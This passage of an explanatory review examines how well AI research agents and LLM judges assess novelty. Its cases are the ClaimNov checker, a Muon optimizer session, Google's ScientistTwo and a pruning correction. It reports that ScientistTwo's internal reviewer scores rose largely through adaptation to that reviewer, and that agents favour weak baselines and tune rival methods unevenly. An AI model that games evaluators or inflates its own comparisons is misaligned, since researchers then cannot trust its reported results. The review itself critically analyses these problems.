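Under this average, a claim that one earlier paper fully covers gets a coverage of only about 0.5 if nine other papers are unrelated to it, even though one paper is enough to make a claim old. The score alone is therefore a poor basis for a verdict, and Liu and colleagues found no threshold that separated old proposals from new ones well.

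One of the most heavily disguised copies shows how the final judge makes up for this. The proposal copied a paper on training models by reinforcement learning. Its three core claims each matched the original at level 4 out of 5 and received novelty scores of 0.38 or 0.39. A fourth claim, about where to test the method, scored 0.75. ClaimNov had labelled that claim as a problem, the type with the highest weight, which raised the proposal's overall novelty to 0.52. Sonnet 4.6 rejected the proposal because one paper covered all its core claims. When the original was no longer in the pool, the proposal passed.

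Splitting a proposal into claims mainly helps the judge avoid rejecting new ideas. When the same judge read the eight closest abstracts instead of the list of claims, it caught slightly more disguises (373 of 380) but rejected 11.8% of the later-published ideas. A stricter rule, which rejects a proposal if any central claim is already known, caught all 380 disguises but rejected 57% of the later-published ideas, as expected, because most research adds something new to what is already known.

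The hybrids test this directly. ClaimNov passed 91 of the 100, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent. But it ranked the paper behind the added contribution first for only 25 of them, while an ordinary keyword ranking did so for 74. Its ranking was also worse than a simple measure of text similarity at finding the papers that reviewers had named in the disputed cases (21% against 37%). ClaimNov is therefore better at deciding which proposals to keep than at identifying the earlier work behind them.

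### When the earlier paper is not in the pool

The disguise test leaves out most of the difficulty of a real search, because the original was one of at most 20 papers. Liu and colleagues enlarged the pool to about 200 for 40 of the originals. With the larger pools, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 most heavily disguised proposals, down from 35. CoI-Agent caught 35, but when the original was missing it rejected eight of the proposals, while ClaimNov rejected one.

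In real use the paper may not turn up at all. To see how much this matters, let p be the share of ideas that are old, r the chance that the search finds the earlier paper, c the chance that the check then rejects the idea, and f the chance that it rejects a new idea. If the check passes every old idea whose source it does not see, the share of old ideas among those that pass is

p(1 − rc) / [p(1 − rc) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

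This example uses ClaimNov's measured rates, c = 0.97 and f = 0.015. It also assumes that half of 1,000 ideas are old and, in the second row, that the search finds the earlier paper 70% of the time. Both assumptions are illustrative, although the 70% is within the range implied by Gupta and Pruthi's experiment.

| | Old ideas that pass | New ideas that pass | Share of passed ideas that are old |
|---|---|---|---|
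| Earlier paper always in the pool | 15 | 492 | 3% |
| Search finds it 70% of the time | 160 | 492 | 25% |

The check is equally good in both rows, but with the weaker search, a quarter of the ideas labelled new are old. Improving the check from 97% to 100% would barely help, because nearly all of these errors come from papers the search didn't find. The calculation also leaves out the lower recall for papers with unusual terms or few citations.

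Deliberate copies may also be easier to recognize than ideas a model comes up with that someone else already had. Opus 4.6 judged that 837 of the 3,000 generated ideas each already existed in a single earlier paper. Liu and colleagues ran ClaimNov on 407 of these, with the matching paper in the pool, and it rejected only 18%. The simpler judge that read abstracts rejected 55%.

Opus's labels are not reliable enough for these figures to be accepted without question. Human annotators checked 15 of the matched ideas and agreed that nine were old. A version of ClaimNov rejected one of those nine, and the simpler judge rejected seven. But the simpler judge also rejected three of the six ideas that the annotators considered new.

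The same audit gives reason to doubt the 1.5% false-alarm rate. The annotators judged that 17 of the 45 later-published ideas, which were supposed to be new, had already been done, and ClaimNov rejected none of those 17. Its false-alarm rate may therefore be low partly because it rarely rejects anything except a close copy. If it caught only 18% of ordinary old ideas, about 45% of the ideas that passed in the example above would be old, even with every earlier paper in the pool, compared with 50% without any check.

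### Models as judges of originality

Some systems ask a model to rate how original an idea seems, without giving it a particular paper to compare the idea with. The 936-agent study. which found a small difference in novelty between agents and humans, relied on similar ratings. Several results from 2026 suggest that such ratings measure something other than what experts mean by novelty.

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested this with research questions, which are easier to judge than complete proposals. A model reconstructed 1,434 questions behind 746 recent papers. Other models read the earlier papers that had influenced this work and wrote five questions of their own. In 50 cases, two experts and two models compared the original paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five and chose the less obvious one. The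 experts did not know which was which.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The result also depends on how the questions are presented. Both models rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' in 27% of cases when they scored each question separately, and in 49% when they saw the questions side by side.

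The experts said many of GPT-5.5's questions sounded like genuine gaps in the literature but were narrow and stayed too close to the papers it had read. The model judges could detect this when asked about it directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the questions for dependence on a single source, on a scale from 0 to 3 where lower is better, and gave the authors' questions 0.47 and GPT-5.5's 1.35. So asking a model judge about a specific known weakness may be more useful than asking it about novelty in general.

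*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared a model's ratings of research ideas with what researchers later published. Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas, half with access to papers from before June 2023 and half without. Jiang then looked for similar papers among 27,589 published over the next 30 months. An idea scored higher if it resembled a highly cited paper or one from a leading conference.

Ideas written with access to earlier papers scored 2.5 times as high as ideas written without it. The model judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same overall ratings and rated the ideas written without access as more novel. Among the ideas written with access, those the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that models overvalue ideas that merely sound new.

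That conclusion goes further than the evidence. An unusual idea is less likely to resemble any later paper, so we would expect some negative correlation even from a perfect judge of novelty. Jiang acknowledges that the method favours conventional ideas. Llama 3.3's training data also ran until December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. The study used only one model as a judge.

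An agent that selects ideas for being unlike everything else may end up with the weaker ones. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature up to the end of 2025, then compared them with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched each other. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in none of the human papers.

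A model can also give plausible reasons for an inaccurate verdict. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a test from 1,381 ideas in papers submitted to ICLR, using the reviewers' novelty scores as the standard. They gave each model an idea with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers on average, so it did not have to search. The models' reasons were much like the reviewers', but their scores often differed significantly from the reviewers' scores. Someone who read only the explanation could easily trust the verdict too much.

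### Experts disagree too

All these comparisons treat human judgment as the standard, but experts often disagree about novelty. Schopf and Färber started with 6,410 submissions and kept only the 3,535 (55%) whose novelty scores all lay within one point of each other. The models were therefore tested on the clearer cases, and they still did poorly. Each reviewer had scored technical and empirical novelty separately, so some of the spread in scores reflects differences between the two kinds of novelty rather than between reviewers.

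The two experts in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues agreed on only 60% of the questions. Because both preferred the authors' questions overall, they would have agreed about 49% of the time by chance, so κ is only about 0.2. Their shared preference is good evidence that the model judges were biased, but their verdict on any single question is not a reliable standard.

Experts agreed slightly more when they judged the same evidence in a study by Shahid and colleagues. Two of the authors first rated 51 ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel, and their agreement (κ) was 0.64. Some disagreements arose because they drew on papers they happened to know. In a second round, they used only the papers provided and chose between novel and not novel, and κ rose to 0.68.

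Eight disagreements remained. In four of them, one expert had overlooked a detail in one of the papers, so the two experts could settle the case by rereading the passage. Readers can check an automated result the same way if it cites a paper and the claim that paper covers, but an originality score of 4 out of 5 doesn't direct them to any passage.

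## Why does finding rival papers not show that a method beats them?

A good literature search gives an agent rival methods to compare with its own, but showing which works best takes experiments under equal conditions. In the twenty-hour optimizer session that Zimmer and colleagues describe, the agent found three rival methods, implemented two and ran a comparison. The researchers still do not claim that the agent's method is better.

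### The optimizer the agent tried to improve

Training a network means repeatedly computing a gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each weight, and then moving the weights. Muon does this for each weight matrix in the hidden layers. It first adds the new gradient Gₜ to a fading sum of earlier gradients, the momentum:

Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

The constant μ is usually 0.95. The momentum matrix equals UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the singular values, which measure the strength of each direction. If Muon used this matrix directly, a few strong directions could dominate the update. It therefore sets all singular values to roughly 1, a step called orthogonalization, and moves the weights by a learning rate η:

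Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · UVᵀ

Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result. It scales the momentum so that no singular value exceeds 1, then applies the same polynomial five times. Each round changes every singular value s as follows:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

After five rounds, a singular value of 0.01 reaches about 0.70, which is close enough to 1 in practice, but a value of 0.0001 reaches only about 0.05. Five rounds are therefore too few when the singular values are very uneven.

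AdamW, the standard optimizer, stores two extra numbers for every weight, and Muon stores one. The agent's task was to find out whether Muon could train better by using the memory it saves. The agent worked with the code from Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, and trained a language model with 124 million parameters for 10,000 steps in each run.

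After more than 40 experiments, the agent had two improvements, weight decay and normalizing the momentum before orthogonalization. The table scales the results so that the original Muon scores 100. The AdamW figure follows from the reported 8% advantage of the full method over AdamW.

| Method | Extra memory | Perplexity (Muon = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2N | about 103 |
| Muon, as in the code | N | 100 |
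| Muon with weight decay | N | about 98 |
| Muon with normalization | 2N | about 97 |
| Both changes, memory-saving variant | N | about 95.2 |
| Both changes, full method | 2N | about 95 |

The memory-saving variant is arguably the more useful result, because it gives almost the whole gain without using the memory the agent was offered.

The agent argued that normalization makes the singular values more even, so five rounds produce a better update. Two papers give some reason to doubt this. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, tried ten rounds and got a more accurate orthogonalization but no better training. Boissin, Massena and colleagues (2025), in *Turbo-Muon*, rescaled the matrix beforehand, which cut the approximation error from 0.17 to 0.06. This let them drop one round, so their models trained faster, but the final results only matched ordinary Muon's.

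Normalization also changes the matrix, so Muon approximates a different UVᵀ, which may be a better direction. An agent could test this by running ordinary Muon with more rounds. If the gap to the normalized version remained, a more accurate approximation would not explain it.

### The baseline was too weak

With weight decay at a rate λ, Muon's update becomes

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η(UVᵀ + λWₜ)

The agent found that adding weight decay to Muon helped, but this was already well known. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* appeared on 24 February 2025, about a year before the agent's session, and a footnote in it mentions that others were making the same change at the time. In that paper, Liu, Su and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. Muon without weight decay was faster at first, but some weights grew too large, and the version with weight decay ended with a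 lower loss. By July 2025, *AdaMuon* was describing weight decay as part of the usual way to scale up Muon.

The benchmark the agent had received already included the fairer baseline, D-Muon, a version of Muon with weight decay. Semenov and colleagues tested it alongside basic Muon and reported that it brought "a major improvement" at all three model sizes. With small batches, basic Muon did worse than AdamW, but D-Muon beat every other method in the shortest runs.

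Against Muon with weight decay, the agent's full method improves perplexity by

(98 − 95) / 98 ≈ 3.1%

and the memory-saving variant by about 2.9%. Zimmer and colleagues report the two contributions separately, so readers can work this out. Someone who saw only the 5% would overestimate the new part of the method by more than half. The 3% may also shrink further, because D-Muon rescales its updates as well, and the agent's weight-decay baseline may not have included this.

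An agent tends to accept the baseline it finds in the project folder. A researcher can prevent this by asking the agent for the strongest published version of the baseline, and by having it search for improvements to the baseline as well as rivals to its own idea.

### What "better than the rivals" requires

Zimmer and colleagues say that a real verdict would need a full comparison across model sizes, training set-ups and concurrent methods. The claim that a method beats its rivals holds only if all of these are true:

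- The agent has found all the serious rivals.
- It has implemented each of them faithfully.
- It has tuned each of them with the same effort as its own method.
- The difference is larger than the noise.
- The result holds for other model sizes and other data.

### Finding the serious rivals

The three methods the agent found were AdaMuon, *NorMuon* (2025) and Muon+. All three were public before Zimmer and colleagues published, and AdaMuon had been out for about eight months, so "concurrent" is a loose description. *Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs* (2026) sorts such methods by where they normalize. All three normalize after orthogonalization, and AdaMuon also reduces the momentum to its signs beforehand.

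The agent's method normalizes before orthogonalization, so its closest relatives are mostly in other papers. These include Turbo-Muon and Li, Fan and Li (2026), *Variance-Adaptive Muon*, which divides the momentum by an estimate of how noisy each gradient entry is. Zimmer and colleagues mention neither among the rivals their agent found. Chang, Shi and colleagues (2026), *MuonEq*, is also close, but it came out in late March, probably too late for the agent to find.

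| Method | First public | Normalizes | Lasting memory beyond Muon's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaMuon | July 2025 | Before and after | One number per weight |
| NorMuon | October 2025 | After | One number per row |
| Turbo-Muon | December 2025 | Before | None |
| Variance-Adaptive Muon | January 2026 | Before | One number per weight |
| Muon+ | February 2026 | After | None |
| MuonEq | March 2026 | Before | None |
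| The agent's method | March 2026 | Before | One number per weight, or none |

By these criteria, the agent's full method looks like Variance-Adaptive Muon and its memory-saving variant looks like MuonEq, but they may be the same methods or quite different ones. Zimmer and colleagues deliberately describe the method in general terms and omit the formula, so outsiders don't know whether it normalizes rows, columns or single entries, or what it stores in the extra memory. Without these details, nobody else can decide whether the method is new or run it against its rivals.

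Shared names can also mislead a search. Boissin and colleagues use "Muon+" for a faster implementation of ordinary Muon that is unrelated to the Muon+ on the agent's list.

### Implementing each rival faithfully

An agent can write a rival optimizer in minutes, but a mistake in the code makes the rival look worse than it is. The agent has little reason to investigate, because the result favours its own method. Such mistakes hurt the results for row normalization and SOAP in Prime Intellect's speedrun.

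Important details of a rival method are easy to miss. According to *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* (2026), NorMuon keeps a running average of the squared entries in each row, uses it to rescale the rows, and then rescales the whole update to a fixed size. If an agent leaves out the last step, it also changes the effective learning rate, so a poor result is only weak evidence against NorMuon.

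The best safeguard is to reproduce a result from the rival method's paper, in that paper's set-up, before comparing the methods. If the rival's code is public, the agent can also check that its own version produces the same update from the same gradient. Zimmer and colleagues do not say which two rivals their agent implemented or give the scores, so readers can't check this part of the work.

### Tuning each method equally

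Most of a new optimizer's advantage can come from tuning. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, examined claims that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. For each of six combinations of model size and data, they tuned eleven optimizers one setting at a time until no change helped. After this tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the best were only about 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

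Much of the new optimizers' claimed advantage over AdamW came from weak baselines. In many papers, the AdamW baseline used settings copied from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those reported for many of the new optimizers.

A comparison can also be unfair when every method uses the same settings. Lion, an optimizer similar to AdamW, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with about 0.1, so a shared value would handicap at least one of them.

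Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a smaller study, *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*. They tuned AdamW, Lion and Sophia separately and got similar results from all three, although Sophia's inventors had claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW. Sophia had the lowest loss, Lion used the least GPU time, and AdamW did best on later tests of the model's abilities.

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, measured how much limited tuning can worsen an optimizer's results. They tried 23 settings for each optimizer on four tasks and scored each run by its validation loss, averaged over the whole run. They then calculated how much worse the score would be, on average, if a researcher had tried only some of the settings.

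| Settings tried | Average loss from limited tuning, AdamW | Average loss from limited tuning, Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

These percentages show that a rival method run with a single random setting can do much worse for reasons unrelated to its design. They are not directly comparable with differences in perplexity, and they depend on which 23 settings the researchers chose. Published default settings should do better than random ones, but they may not suit a new model or dataset.

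Research agents are well suited to tuning rival methods, since they can run long, repetitive sweeps overnight. But they spend most of a session on their own method and tune its settings along the way. A rival that an agent implements near the end would need comparable tuning, and Zimmer and colleagues do not report how much the two rivals received. A simple rule would be to set the same number of runs for each method in advance. Akhtar and colleagues warn that equal numbers of runs don't guarantee equal coverage, because one method may have more settings or be more sensitive to them.

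Unequal tuning can also work against the new method. Li, Fan and Li ran their method with settings that others had tuned for Muon, and it still reached Muon's final loss 1.33 times as fast on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. This gain is more convincing than one from a method that received extra tuning, though the method's inventors reported it themselves.

### Telling a difference from noise

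The agent's 5% gain over Muon is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the improved versions of Muon are much smaller. Chang and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 model three times with each of several methods and reported the average perplexity and its spread.

| Method | Perplexity | Improvement over Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 26.48 ± 0.12 | – |
| Muon | 25.23 ± 0.08 | – |
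| Mousse | 25.16 ± 0.10 | 0.3% |
| Muon+ | 25.12 ± 0.08 | 0.4% |
| AdaMuon | 24.99 ± 0.13 | 1.0% |
| MuonEq | 24.88 ± 0.02 | 1.4% |

MuonEq clearly beats Muon here. Its lead over AdaMuon is only 0.11, about the same as the spread between AdaMuon's own runs. Suppose that s is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the true difference between two methods. For δ to be twice the standard error of the comparison, each method needs about

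n = 8 · (s/δ)²

runs. With s = 0.10 and δ = 0.11, that makes seven runs per method, and Chang and colleagues had three. An agent can easily do this calculation and run the extra seeds. It is more likely to go wrong by picking its own best variant out of dozens and comparing that lucky score with a single version of each rival, so it has to measure the winner again on new seeds.

### Other sizes, other data and the clock

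The agent tested only one architecture and one dataset, which is a serious limitation because the same change can help by very different amounts in different settings. Compared with Muon using the same kind of momentum, MuonEq reduced perplexity by 3.1% on a Llama model with 130 million parameters, 1.5% on one with 350 million, and 2.5% on one with a billion. The reduction was 1.4% on the small GPT-2 model, which is about as large as the smallest Llama model but was trained on different data. Tuning may explain some of this variation, since Chang and colleagues tried seven learning rates for the smallest Llama model and only two for the largest.

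The ranking of methods can also change. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that Muon was the best optimizer when models were trained on relatively little data, but Kron and SOAP overtook it at eight times the usual amount. The order also changed within single training runs as the learning rate fell, so an agent that stops runs early to save time may choose the wrong optimizer.

Even careful benchmarks can disagree. Semenov and colleagues trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 GPU-hours, and ranked AdEMAMix and MARS above Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that Muon beat MARS, and they attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with at most about 0.1 million tokens per step, while Wen, Hall and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. They also cite differences in tuning for larger models. Both results may well be right for the conditions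 tested.

Which method does better also depends on what the comparison holds equal. In the experiments of Akhtar and colleagues, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs of runs when both were trained on the same amount of data. With equal training time, AdamW had the lower averaged loss on both language models, by 3.4% and 7.0%. Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time on these small models. Faster implementations and larger models reduce that share considerably, so the result doesn't show that AdamW is generally faster. Zimmer and colleagues' agent compared methods after the same number of steps and kept track of memory, so a claim that its method saves time would need a separate measurement.

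An agent can run some of these tests if it has the budget, but a model with a billion parameters takes far more computing power than one with 124 million. The agent may also choose test conditions too similar to those in which it developed the method. *Survey of Optimizers (2026)* concludes that the design ideas behind these methods will outlast any current ranking. This suggests that such sessions would be more useful if they had the more modest aim of establishing when a change helps and by how much.

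### Does ScientistTwo beat the human state of the art?

The boldest claim to beat published human methods comes from Google's ScientistTwo, presented in September 2026 and running mainly on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. The system starts from a paper accepted at a leading conference, looks for weaknesses in the paper's method and tries to develop a better one. Nam, Pfister and colleagues report that it succeeded on 86 of 107 problems, and that on those 86 it improved on the human method by an average of 25.2%.

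The average overstates the typical result. The median improvement was 7.7%, so a minority of very large gains pulls the average up. Both figures also exclude the 21 failures. Counting each failure as zero improvement lowers the average to about 20% and also lowers the median.

ScientistTwo tries to beat the method in the paper it starts from. That method is a much stronger baseline than the Muon code without weight decay, because reviewers had accepted it as an advance. But "human state of the art" should mean the best method available when ScientistTwo ran. Many of the papers came from NeurIPS 2025, and other researchers had months to improve on them, so beating the original method does not show that ScientistTwo also beat later methods.

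One agent reproduces the human method on part of the benchmark. New ideas then have to pass a critic agent, but this reproduction does not. On the full benchmark, the system compares its own result with the human method's published result, so a poor reproduction can't distort that comparison, though differences in software or evaluation still could.

An integrity audit of 49 papers found that all the reported scores were reproducible and that the code always matched the described method, though 11 of the papers had failed the code check before specialized agents corrected them. The audit is good evidence that the numbers are real, but it does not test whether the comparison was fair.

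The comparison is weakest on tuning. The system repeatedly adjusts a promising idea and develops further ideas from the results, spending about two and a half days and $3,765 on an average problem. The human method gets no comparable treatment, although its authors presumably tuned it for their paper. Nam and colleagues' comparison with AutoSOTA, an older system that changes existing code to improve a single score, shows how much this difference could matter.

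| Papers both systems improved | AutoSOTA, median gain (average) | ScientistTwo, median gain (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 33 from NeurIPS 2025 | 3.7% (8.5%) | 7.0% (13.9%) |
| 4 from ICLR 2026 | 5.0% (7.2%) | 2.2% (3.8%) |

Nam and colleagues found that AutoSOTA had made only small configuration edits to the ICLR papers' methods, with no new algorithm. Those edits still brought larger gains than ScientistTwo's new methods on the same four papers. Four papers are too few to rank the systems, and the two did not optimize exactly the same scores. But the result shows that tuning alone can improve published methods, so part of ScientistTwo's advantage may also come from tuning.

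Noise is also a concern because ScientistTwo picks the best of several candidate ideas using the same benchmark on which it reports success. The team calculated the gains by having a language model read each paper's main table ten times and averaging the readings. This reduces reading errors but not the random variation in the experiments.

Small gains need particular care. For example, ScientistTwo's forecasting method lowered the average squared error on seven datasets from 0.1940 to 0.1892, or 2.5%. The average absolute error fell only from 0.2492 to 0.2488, or 0.2%, and on one dataset both errors got worse. The table doesn't report the spread across seeds, so readers can't tell whether such differences would appear again if the experiments were repeated.

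ScientistTwo tests ideas on several datasets and metrics, while Zimmer and colleagues' agent used one dataset. The variety makes it harder for a method to succeed by fitting one test, although the same datasets also guide ScientistTwo's search.

### AI reviewers as evidence

ScientistTwo also uses AI reviewers. One of them, ScholarPeer, criticizes drafts during a session until they score 8 out of 10 or the review budget runs out. Afterwards, Nam and colleagues use its ratings as evidence of quality. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer was not used in writing the papers, so its ratings are a useful check. The table shows the average scores for the 49 successful problems from ICML 2026.

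| | ScholarPeer | Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistTwo, before any review round | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| After one round | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| After two rounds | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| 64 human papers that supplied the ICML problems | 6.9 | 6.1 |

ScholarPeer's average score rose by 2.4 points, while the independent Stanford reviewer's hardly changed. ScholarPeer also rated ScientistTwo's papers above the human ones, whereas the Stanford reviewer did the opposite. Nam and colleagues point out that the share of papers the Stanford reviewer would accept rose from 49% to 69%, so the revisions probably did improve the papers somewhat. But most of the gain in ScholarPeer's score seems to reflect adaptation to ScholarPeer itself.

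Nine human reviewers also compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human papers and rated the two groups about equal overall. They slightly preferred the human papers for the soundness of the method and ScientistTwo's for the choice of baselines and benchmarks. Their ratings are better evidence of the papers' quality than the AI ratings, but reviewers can't tell from a finished paper how a rival method would have performed with more tuning.

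A direct test would give the original human method the same computing budget and coding agents, let the agents change only its settings, and compare both methods on new seeds. This could nearly double the cost per problem, but it would show how much of the improvement comes from new ideas.

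## What does a careful human novelty check involve, and how much can be delegated?

In a careful novelty check, a researcher compares each part of a contribution with the closest earlier work, then words the claim to match the results. Agents can already do much of the searching and comparing. But some of the evidence is unpublished, and a person still has to take responsibility for the final claim.

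### The steps of the check

A check can follow nine steps:

1. Split the contribution into separate claims. A new method may combine a known diagnosis, an old formula and a new measurement.
2. Write each claim as an equation or a procedure, without its new name.
3. List other names for the same operation, and other fields that might have needed it.
4. Search under each name, then follow citations backward and forward from the closest papers.
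5. Look in code repositories, theses, recorded talks and submissions under review. (ICLR makes its submissions public while reviewers are still reading them.)
6. Compare dates, and check which version of a paper first contained the relevant part.
7. Ask specialists, who may know of work that nobody published.
8. Record the closest earlier work for each claim and how it differs.
9. Word the claim so that it covers only what is left.

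The second step makes the others much easier. An equation would have shown that the "resonance graph" presented as original in an AI-written proposal was a published matrix under a new name. An equation also saves specialists time, since an expert can often recognize a formula in a minute but may need an hour to find it in a draft.

### A worked case: repairing pruned models

The pruning project of Zimmer and colleagues is a good test. The agent was originally asked to repair the team's method for choosing which weights to remove from a language model. It established that the method was mathematically flawed. While looking for the cause, it noticed that pruning damages a weight matrix unevenly. Each row of the matrix produces one output, and some rows lost over 50% of their output magnitude while others lost less than 10%.

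The agent then wrote a short correction that restores the balance across rows and columns. The correction lowered perplexity by 18–50% on five model sizes, from 125 million to 9 billion parameters, and worked with three model families and two pruning methods. Zimmer and colleagues call it "a novel weight reconstruction method". They describe no literature search for it, although they were very cautious about the novelty of their agent's optimizer. They do say that none of their case studies is a finished paper.

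The first two steps turn this into claims that someone can look up. Let W be the original weights and M the mask, which is 1 for each weight that stays and 0 for each one removed. A correction that rescales rows and columns has the form

W′ᵢⱼ = rᵢ · cⱼ · Mᵢⱼ · Wᵢⱼ

where rᵢ is the factor for row i and cⱼ the factor for column j. The claims are then that pruning weakens some outputs more than others, that rescaling the surviving weights repairs much of the damage, that simple formulas for rows and columns are enough, and that the factors should take the layer's typical inputs into account.

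Inconsistent terminology is a serious obstacle to a novelty check. Earlier papers call related corrections bias correction, mask tuning, renormalization, magnitude compensation and energy compensation, so a search for "weight reconstruction" could miss most of them.

The diagnosis has clear predecessors. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025) shows why the variance of a network's activations, the values passed from layer to layer, falls after pruning. *Vanishing Feature* (2024) reached a similar diagnosis in another field, model merging, which combines several trained networks into one. Its remedy, a renormalization called REPAIR, was developed for merged networks but also significantly improved pruned ones. Both papers study image classifiers, so a search limited to language models could miss them.

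Rescaling the surviving weights is even older. *Post-training deep neural network pruning via layer-wise calibration* (2021) corrects the remaining weights of each output to have the same mean and variance as before pruning. Another early example can be found through a citation in *Weaken to Strengthen* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models. The paper restores the size of each row after pruning and credits 2021 work by Hayou and colleagues on rescaling. This comparison is in an appendix, so an agent that reads only abstracts would miss it. The paper itself appeared in October 2026, too late to count as prior art, but its reference list is still useful.

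The closest match is a preprint dated 10 February 2026, about a month before Zimmer and colleagues published. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction*, rescale first the columns and then the rows of a pruned matrix. Their factor for a row is

s = √(E_original / E_pruned)

where E is the sum of the squared differences between the row's weights and the row's original mean. The method needs no retraining and works with any mask. The row step is nearly the same operation as the one from 2021.

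Yu and colleagues tested the correction with Wanda, one of the two pruning methods in the agent's project. With half the weights removed, perplexity fell from 10.60 to 7.75 (27%) on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 6.41 to 6.27 on LLaMA-2-7B. On LLaMA-3-70B it rose from 5.80 to 6.83. The agent's correction helped on every model tested, but those models were smaller and mostly had 60% of their weights removed, so these results can't be used to tell which correction is better.

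Some other methods resemble the agent's idea only loosely. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023) removes whole groups of weights and adds a constant to make up for their average contribution. *Prune&Comp* (2025) removes entire layers and compensates with a single factor. Mask tuning is closer. It uses least squares to find the scale factors that best restore a layer's output, and *Reconstruct the Pruned Model without Any Retraining* (2024) describes it as an existing technique. *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (May 2026) adjusts each channel of an image network separately, but it appeared too late to show that the agent's idea was already known.

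| Claim | Closest earlier work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning weakens the signal, and unevenly | *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, February 2025 | The weakening is known; the row-by-row figures for language models may be new |
| Rescaling the surviving weights helps | *Post-training deep neural network pruning via layer-wise calibration*, April 2021 | Known |
| Simple formulas for rows and columns work with any mask | Yu and colleagues, February 2026 | Published about a month earlier |
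| The factors depend on the layer's inputs | Mask tuning, before July 2024 | Known in general; the agent's version is undecided |
| The correction achieves 92% of the least-squares gain | No direct equivalent among these papers | Undecided without the formula |

### Where the published detail runs out

Zimmer and colleagues do not give the formula. They say that the agent measured "activation-weighted output magnitude", and several different corrections fit that description.

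A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a row has the weights 2, −1 and −1, and its three inputs have typical sizes of 1, 1 and 3. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input, which gives 2, 1 and 3, so it removes the second weight. The correction for this row could then be any of these:

| Quantity to restore | Before pruning | After pruning | Factor for the row |
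|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights, as in the row step of Yu and colleagues | 6 | 5 | √(6/5) ≈ 1.10 |
| Sum of weight size times input size | 6 | 5 | 6/5 = 1.20 |
| Size of the output, if the inputs are uncorrelated | √14 | √13 | √(14/13) ≈ 1.04 |

If the agent used the first formula for both rows and columns, its method is essentially the one Yu and colleagues already published. If it used either of the other formulas, its method is a variant that also uses information about the inputs. That variant could still be valuable, but showing this would require running both corrections on the same pruned models.

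Until the formula is public, a fair description would omit the word "novel" and say that the agent found a simple rescaling of rows and columns, closely related to earlier corrections, that comes near the least-squares limit on the models tested.

The case also shows that expertise does not replace a novelty check. Zimmer and colleagues had published on pruning before, but they could have known some of this literature well and still missed a preprint that was a few weeks old.

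### Concurrent work

Conferences have rules for such near-coincidences because authors can't be expected to compare their method with a paper that came out just before the deadline. The cut-off dates change every year, and conferences differ in which papers they count.

NeurIPS 2025, which had a mid-May deadline, generally treated papers that appeared online after 1 March 2025 as contemporaneous. Reviewers were not supposed to reject a submission because of a comparison with such a paper, but authors still had to cite and discuss it. ICLR 2025 had its deadline on 1 October 2024 and did not require comparisons with papers published on or after 1 July 2024. Under its guide, only publication at a peer-reviewed venue counted, and authors might be excused for not knowing about a preprint.

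The two rules would treat the preprint by Yu and colleagues differently. If a conference with a deadline in May 2026 set its cutoff as far before the deadline as NeurIPS does, a preprint from 10 February would count as earlier work. Under ICLR's wording, the preprint alone would not require a comparison. These rules decide only what reviewers may hold against a submission, so a paper can satisfy them and still be wrong to call its method the first of its kind.

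NeurIPS also required authors to treat any paper that had influenced their work as earlier work, whatever its date. A research agent may read hundreds of papers in a session and build on one of them without saying so, so authors can only follow the rule if they keep a log of what the agent opened and when. The log also helps to show that an idea was independent, because authors can compare it with the Git history, which dates the first version of the code.

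### Who answers for the paper

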